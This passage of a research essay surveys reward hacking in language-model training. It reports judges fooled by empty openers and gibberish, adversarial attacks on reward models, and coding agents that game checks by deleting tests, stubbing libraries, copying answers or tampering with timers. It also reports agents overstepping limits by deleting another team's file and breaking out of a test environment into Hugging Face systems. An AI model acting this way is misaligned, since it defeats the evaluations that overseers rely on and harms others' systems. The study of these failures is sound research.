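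This explanation is plausible but poorly tested. EleutherAI's coding models learned to exploit faulty tests faster when prompted to look for exploits, which suggests that a model's knowledge matters most when something prompts the model to use it. But a prompt changes what the model tries as well as what it knows. A cleaner experiment would be to pretrain two models that differ only in whether descriptions of cheating were removed from their training text, then train both with the same faulty reward.

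## Has reinforcement learning on language models found such exploits?

Reinforcement learning on language models has found such exploits at least twice. In both cases, the reward depended only on whether another language model judged the answer correct, and the policy learned to earn it with text that answered nothing. Most other reported exploits look more familiar, such as padded answers and programs that cheat on their tests. It is often unclear whether the model learned those tricks during reinforcement learning or could already use them.

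### Summaries that got worse

An early warning came from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), in which OpenAI researchers trained language models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. A reward model learned from people's choices between pairs of summaries, and PPO trained the policy on the reward model's scores, minus a KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy. To find out how far a policy can safely move, the researchers trained policies with a range of penalty weights and asked people to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones.

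Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores and people's preferences moved in opposite directions. One heavily optimised policy had a KL divergence of 250 nats from its starting point. Its summaries were at most 48 tokens long, so the divergence was more than 5 nats per token, which means a typical token had become about 180 times as probable as before.

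The policy had moved so far from its starting point that it was probably exploiting the reward model's errors on unfamiliar text, but part of the decline in quality may have come from the reward model's bias towards longer summaries, which was present even on ordinary ones. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model preferred the shorter version 62.6 percent of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4 percent of the time. Quality also rose and then fell when the team optimised ROUGE, a fixed formula that counts words shared with a reference summary. A decline in quality is therefore not enough to identify an off-manifold exploit.

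The same caution applies to more recent results. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a policy trained with a weak automatic grader peaked on a separate medical benchmark at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A policy trained with a stronger grader was still improving when training ended.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar V, 2026) used a task in which a program can compute the true reward exactly. The model had to cite the reasons for access-control decisions. One deliberately weakened verifier checked only whether the cited reasons were sufficient, and the policy learned to pad its list. Its score reached 0.940, while the true faithfulness of its reasons fell from 0.731 to 0.667 on 96 held-out episodes. This is a misspecified reward, because such a verifier rewards padding even in ordinary answers.

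### An opener instead of an answer

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a clearer case by accident. They were training Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 30,000 questions. A much larger model from the same family was given each question, a reference answer and the smaller model's response. The reward was 1 if the larger model judged that the response matched the reference, and 0 otherwise.

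During the run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence rose sharply. On 5,000 other questions, 94 percent of the finished policy's responses were only the words "Thought Process:". Nearly all the rest were similar openers, such as a promise to solve the problem step by step. The judge accepted about 90 percent of these responses.

This is an off-manifold exploit, because the judge was meant to compare final answers and it failed on responses that had none. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large judge sometimes solves the question itself, then compares the reference with its own answer instead of the policy's. They tested ten empty responses, including a blank space and a colon, with and without the question in the judge's prompt. On school mathematics problems, removing the question cut the average acceptance rate from 88 percent to zero. On general reasoning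 questions, the rate fell only from 62 to 50 percent, so their explanation accounts for at best part of the failure.

The run rewarded correct answers, and nobody was looking for a flaw. It is therefore direct evidence that a search can find such exploits without being aimed at failures. However, it is a single run, and the paper also plots another that did not collapse.

The exploit was also close to the starting policy. Language models often open their answers with such phrases but rarely stop there. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 of the starting model's responses was nothing but an opener. The run drew 120,000 responses, four per question, so about 12 would have shown the exploit. Raising its probability to 1 would add 9.2 nats of KL divergence. At the run's penalty weight of 0.01, and ignoring its rescaling of rewards, the added penalty would be 0.09 reward units, while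 raising the acceptance rate from 50 to 90 percent would gain 0.4.

### Symbols and gibberish

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports stranger outputs from equally ordinary training. The policy was trained on mathematics, and a program with hand-written rules checked its final answers. Such programs almost never accept a wrong answer, but they rejected 14 percent of correct ones, often because of an unexpected format. The researchers therefore had a small language model recheck the rejected answers.

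With an off-the-shelf model as the second judge, the policy's average score on six mathematics benchmarks reached 57.3, compared with 55.0 using the rules alone. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the judge on labelled examples. It recognised 62 percent of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49 percent, and made fewer mistakes among the answers it accepted. But after about 450 training iterations, the policy learned to get wrong answers past the fine-tuned judge by writing single symbols and gibberish, and its best average score was 55.6. The runs with the original judge and with the rules alone showed no such exploitation.

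Fine-tuning had made the judge more accurate on ordinary answers but easier to exploit with strange ones, so anyone choosing a judge by its accuracy on ordinary answers would have chosen the wrong one. Similarly, the short-range accuracy of Singh's learned simulators for the ANYmal robot poorly predicted how useful they were for training.

A lone symbol is only a token or two away from normal output. Gibberish seems much further away, but if a judge accepts many different kinds, their combined probability may not be tiny. The judge's design also seems to matter. Huang and colleagues found that hand-made patterns easily fooled judges that write out their reasoning before the verdict, but were much less effective against judges that give only a verdict. A training run with a verdict-only judge showed no exploitation.

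### Same sampling, different reward

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* offers the most direct comparison of training with and without an adversarial objective. In its synthetic experiment, a reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for human judgement, and smaller reward models learned from its preferences. One policy was trained on a small reward model in the ordinary way for 150 steps, three times the number that gave the best results.

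The adversarial policy used the same kind of algorithm but a different reward:

r_adv = R₁ − λR₂, if R₁ is above the starting policy's average for that prompt

Here R₁ is the score from the target reward model, and R₂ is the score from a second reward model trained with a different random seed. Responses that miss the threshold always earn less than those that pass it. The weight λ was around 10, so once a response passed the threshold, the policy gained far more by lowering R₂ than by raising R₁. Training therefore favored text that the target model scored highly and the second model scored very low.

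An attempt succeeded if the target scored it higher than another response and the better judge scored it lower. Under the strict standard, the target had to rate the response above average and the 70-billion-parameter model had to rate it about two standard deviations below average. The team also attacked three leading reward models, using people as the judges. The table includes a form of direct input search that replaces words with synonyms.

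| Target and standard | Prolonged ordinary training | Synonym swaps | Adversarial objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, normal standard | 7.6% | 18.8% | 100% |
| Synthetic, strict standard | 1.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Skywork 27B, human judges | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B, human judges | 24% | 13% | 83% |
| Nemotron 340B, human judges | 18% | 18% | 79% |

The synthetic success rate of 100 percent overstates how reliable a single attack is. The team generated four attacks per prompt and kept the one on which the two reward models disagreed most. If each attack had an independent 70 percent chance of success, at least one of the four would succeed 99 percent of the time. But this selection can't account for a gap this large.

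The successful attacks were plainly bad answers. Skywork's reward model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron's to long text with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B's to text without punctuation. The over-optimised policy often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

The search aimed at failures found many more of them than ordinary training did, but this doesn't show that the assumption is right. Both policies learned only from their own samples, so sampling alone didn't keep the ordinary policy away from bad text. It more likely avoided bad text because good answers also raised its score and were easier to reach. Under the adversarial reward, good answers no longer raised the score, because the second reward model also scored them highly. When the team gave the two reward models equal weight, strict success on the training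 prompts fell from 93 to 16 percent.

The ordinary runs may also have been too short. They lasted 150 steps in the synthetic experiment and 240 against the three leading reward models, whereas Huang and colleagues saw gibberish appear after about 450 iterations. Step counts from different set-ups are only roughly comparable, but a low rate after 150 steps is weak evidence that the rate would stay low over several thousand.

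### Starting from gibberish

A policy that begins as a fluent language model rarely writes gibberish, so it has little chance to learn whether gibberish gets a high reward. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used a fixed table to replace each token in the policy's response with another before passing the response to the reward model. The policy's most natural sentences therefore reached the reward model as gibberish.

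The policy then trained on the reward model's scores, with no access to its weights or gradients. Zhang and colleagues counted a response as a success if it scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The success rate rose from 1.1 percent before training to 100 percent by the end. Strings of random tokens never succeeded, so training had to find particular patterns rather than just any nonsense. The method also reached a success rate of 92.9 percent on a second reward model.

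Much like the random starts for the attackers in Go and the robot games, the relabelling put the policy in a region that competent behaviour would never reach. It also kept the policy from earning reward by writing good answers, which it could hardly do through a scrambled vocabulary. The experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning can find extreme exploits from scores alone once it starts in a suitable region, but not that ordinary training reaches such a region. Zhang and colleagues also turned off the KL penalty and report no run without relabelling, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

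### Training reward models on the attacks

If unfamiliar text is the problem, one remedy is to train the reward model on it. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, cut each down to its first sentence, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The resulting judges accepted almost none of the ten empty responses, even though the training data contained none of those exact phrases. Huang and colleagues' judge had become easier to exploit after fine-tuning, so the content of the extra data evidently matters more than fine-tuning itself.

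In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, the team added about 1,000 of its own successful attacks to the training data, trained a new reward model, attacked it again and repeated the process. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. Ordinary training on the final reward model improved the policy for two to three times as many steps as before, though its best result was only slightly better. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224.

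KataGo's remaining beatable after nine rounds of similar training is a reason for caution. This attack looks for disagreement between two reward models, so it misses any error that both share. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) found that training against one kind of attack often gave little protection against others, and that reward models can look misleadingly robust when the attacker makes few attempts. Their searches tried up to 131,072 altered texts each. Combining several kinds of adversarial training worked better, and it reduced reward hacking when they used the reward models to train policies.

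### Agents that cheat on tests

Coding agents usually get their reward from a program that runs tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists the known tricks: changing or deleting the tests, writing special cases for the test inputs, and exiting early with a code that signals success. An agent may also recover the official solution if the project's history still contains it. A programmer reading the log would understand any of these tricks immediately.

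Many examples come from large commercial models. The essay *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes an OpenAI training run in which a model had to repair a project until its tests passed. After an error involving the data library Pandas, the model wrote a dummy version of Pandas, then replaced 19 other files with dummies until everything passed. In another case, the testing organisation METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a faster program. The model copied the output of the reference solution, calling this a "cheating route" in a comment, and later tampered with the timer. The essay argues that older systems found exploits by accident, while newer ones often work out how they are scored and cheat on purpose.

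Experiments with smaller models leave the role of training uncertain. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker and put hints about the flaw in every problem description. In one run without a prompt to look for exploits, measured cheating grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Many of the programs counted as cheats were genuine but faulty attempts to solve the problem that had passed an inadequate test.

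The researchers then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 percent. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used about 25 percent and Qwen less than 5 percent. Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when prompted.

Other researchers give the models information they can use to cheat in advance. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), the models either read a description of the hacks in their instructions or trained beforehand on synthetic documents about the testing software. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes runs in which the training prompt included a sentence saying that the model could overwrite the checking function. When the researchers removed that sentence at test time,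 cheating almost disappeared. These designs are useful for studying what happens after a model learns to cheat, but they can't show that reinforcement learning would have discovered the hack without that information.

Deng and colleagues give better evidence of discovery, because their models came to favour a cheat that was rare at first. They also report that the same starting policy can begin cheating at very different times depending on the training settings.

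### Strange, or merely dishonest?

Finished models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds a rate of 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations.

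All these models have presumably read about deleted tests and copied answers, so knowledge of cheating is unlikely to explain why their rates range from 0.8 to 62.8 percent. Differences in later training are a more plausible cause, but the rates can't confirm this because they describe the finished models, not their training. The rates also include behavior other than fooling a scorer. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

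A cheat can be off-manifold and also come from pretraining, because the first depends on where the scorer is accurate and the second on where the policy starts. A program with special cases for the visible tests does pass those tests, so the fault is in the reward, which relies on too few tests. If the program instead exits early, the testing software records a success for tests that never ran. This is an error in the source of the score, like the overflow in Feldt's aircraft-landing simulator, but programmers know this trick well, and a language model can learn it from their writing.

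One coding exploit in the essay's collection came from an agent that Sakana AI used to speed up programs. The evaluation ran the original program first and left its answer in memory, and the agent's program returned that answer without calculating anything. Sakana missed the flaw, and outside researchers found it after the release. The evaluator had a real error that its designers had not considered, but the case is not evidence about reinforcement learning, because the agent was searching for faster code, not training a policy.

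Part of the sampling argument also doesn't apply to an agent that can read code or try commands. Evolution and PPO learn about a simulator only from the scores they receive, whereas a language model may read the scoring program, notice a mistake and write the exploit at the first attempt. A series of twenty actions that would otherwise be unlikely becomes likely once the model has a plan that calls for them. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Blind trial and error would be very unlikely to produce that sequence of actions, but its purpose is easy to understand.

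The type of scorer probably explains much of why some cheats are readable and others are empty or garbled. A neural judge scores any text, including text unlike anything in its training data. A testing program usually rejects gibberish, which won't run, so an agent has to find a specific flaw in the software, and the flaws that programmers have written about are the easiest to find.

Reporting may exaggerate the contrast. When a log shows an agent deleting a test, the cheating is obvious, but a run that ends in symbols or two-word answers looks like failed training, and a busy team may just restart it. Zhao and colleagues described their own run as "collapsed", and found the exploit because they went back to check what the judge had been accepting.
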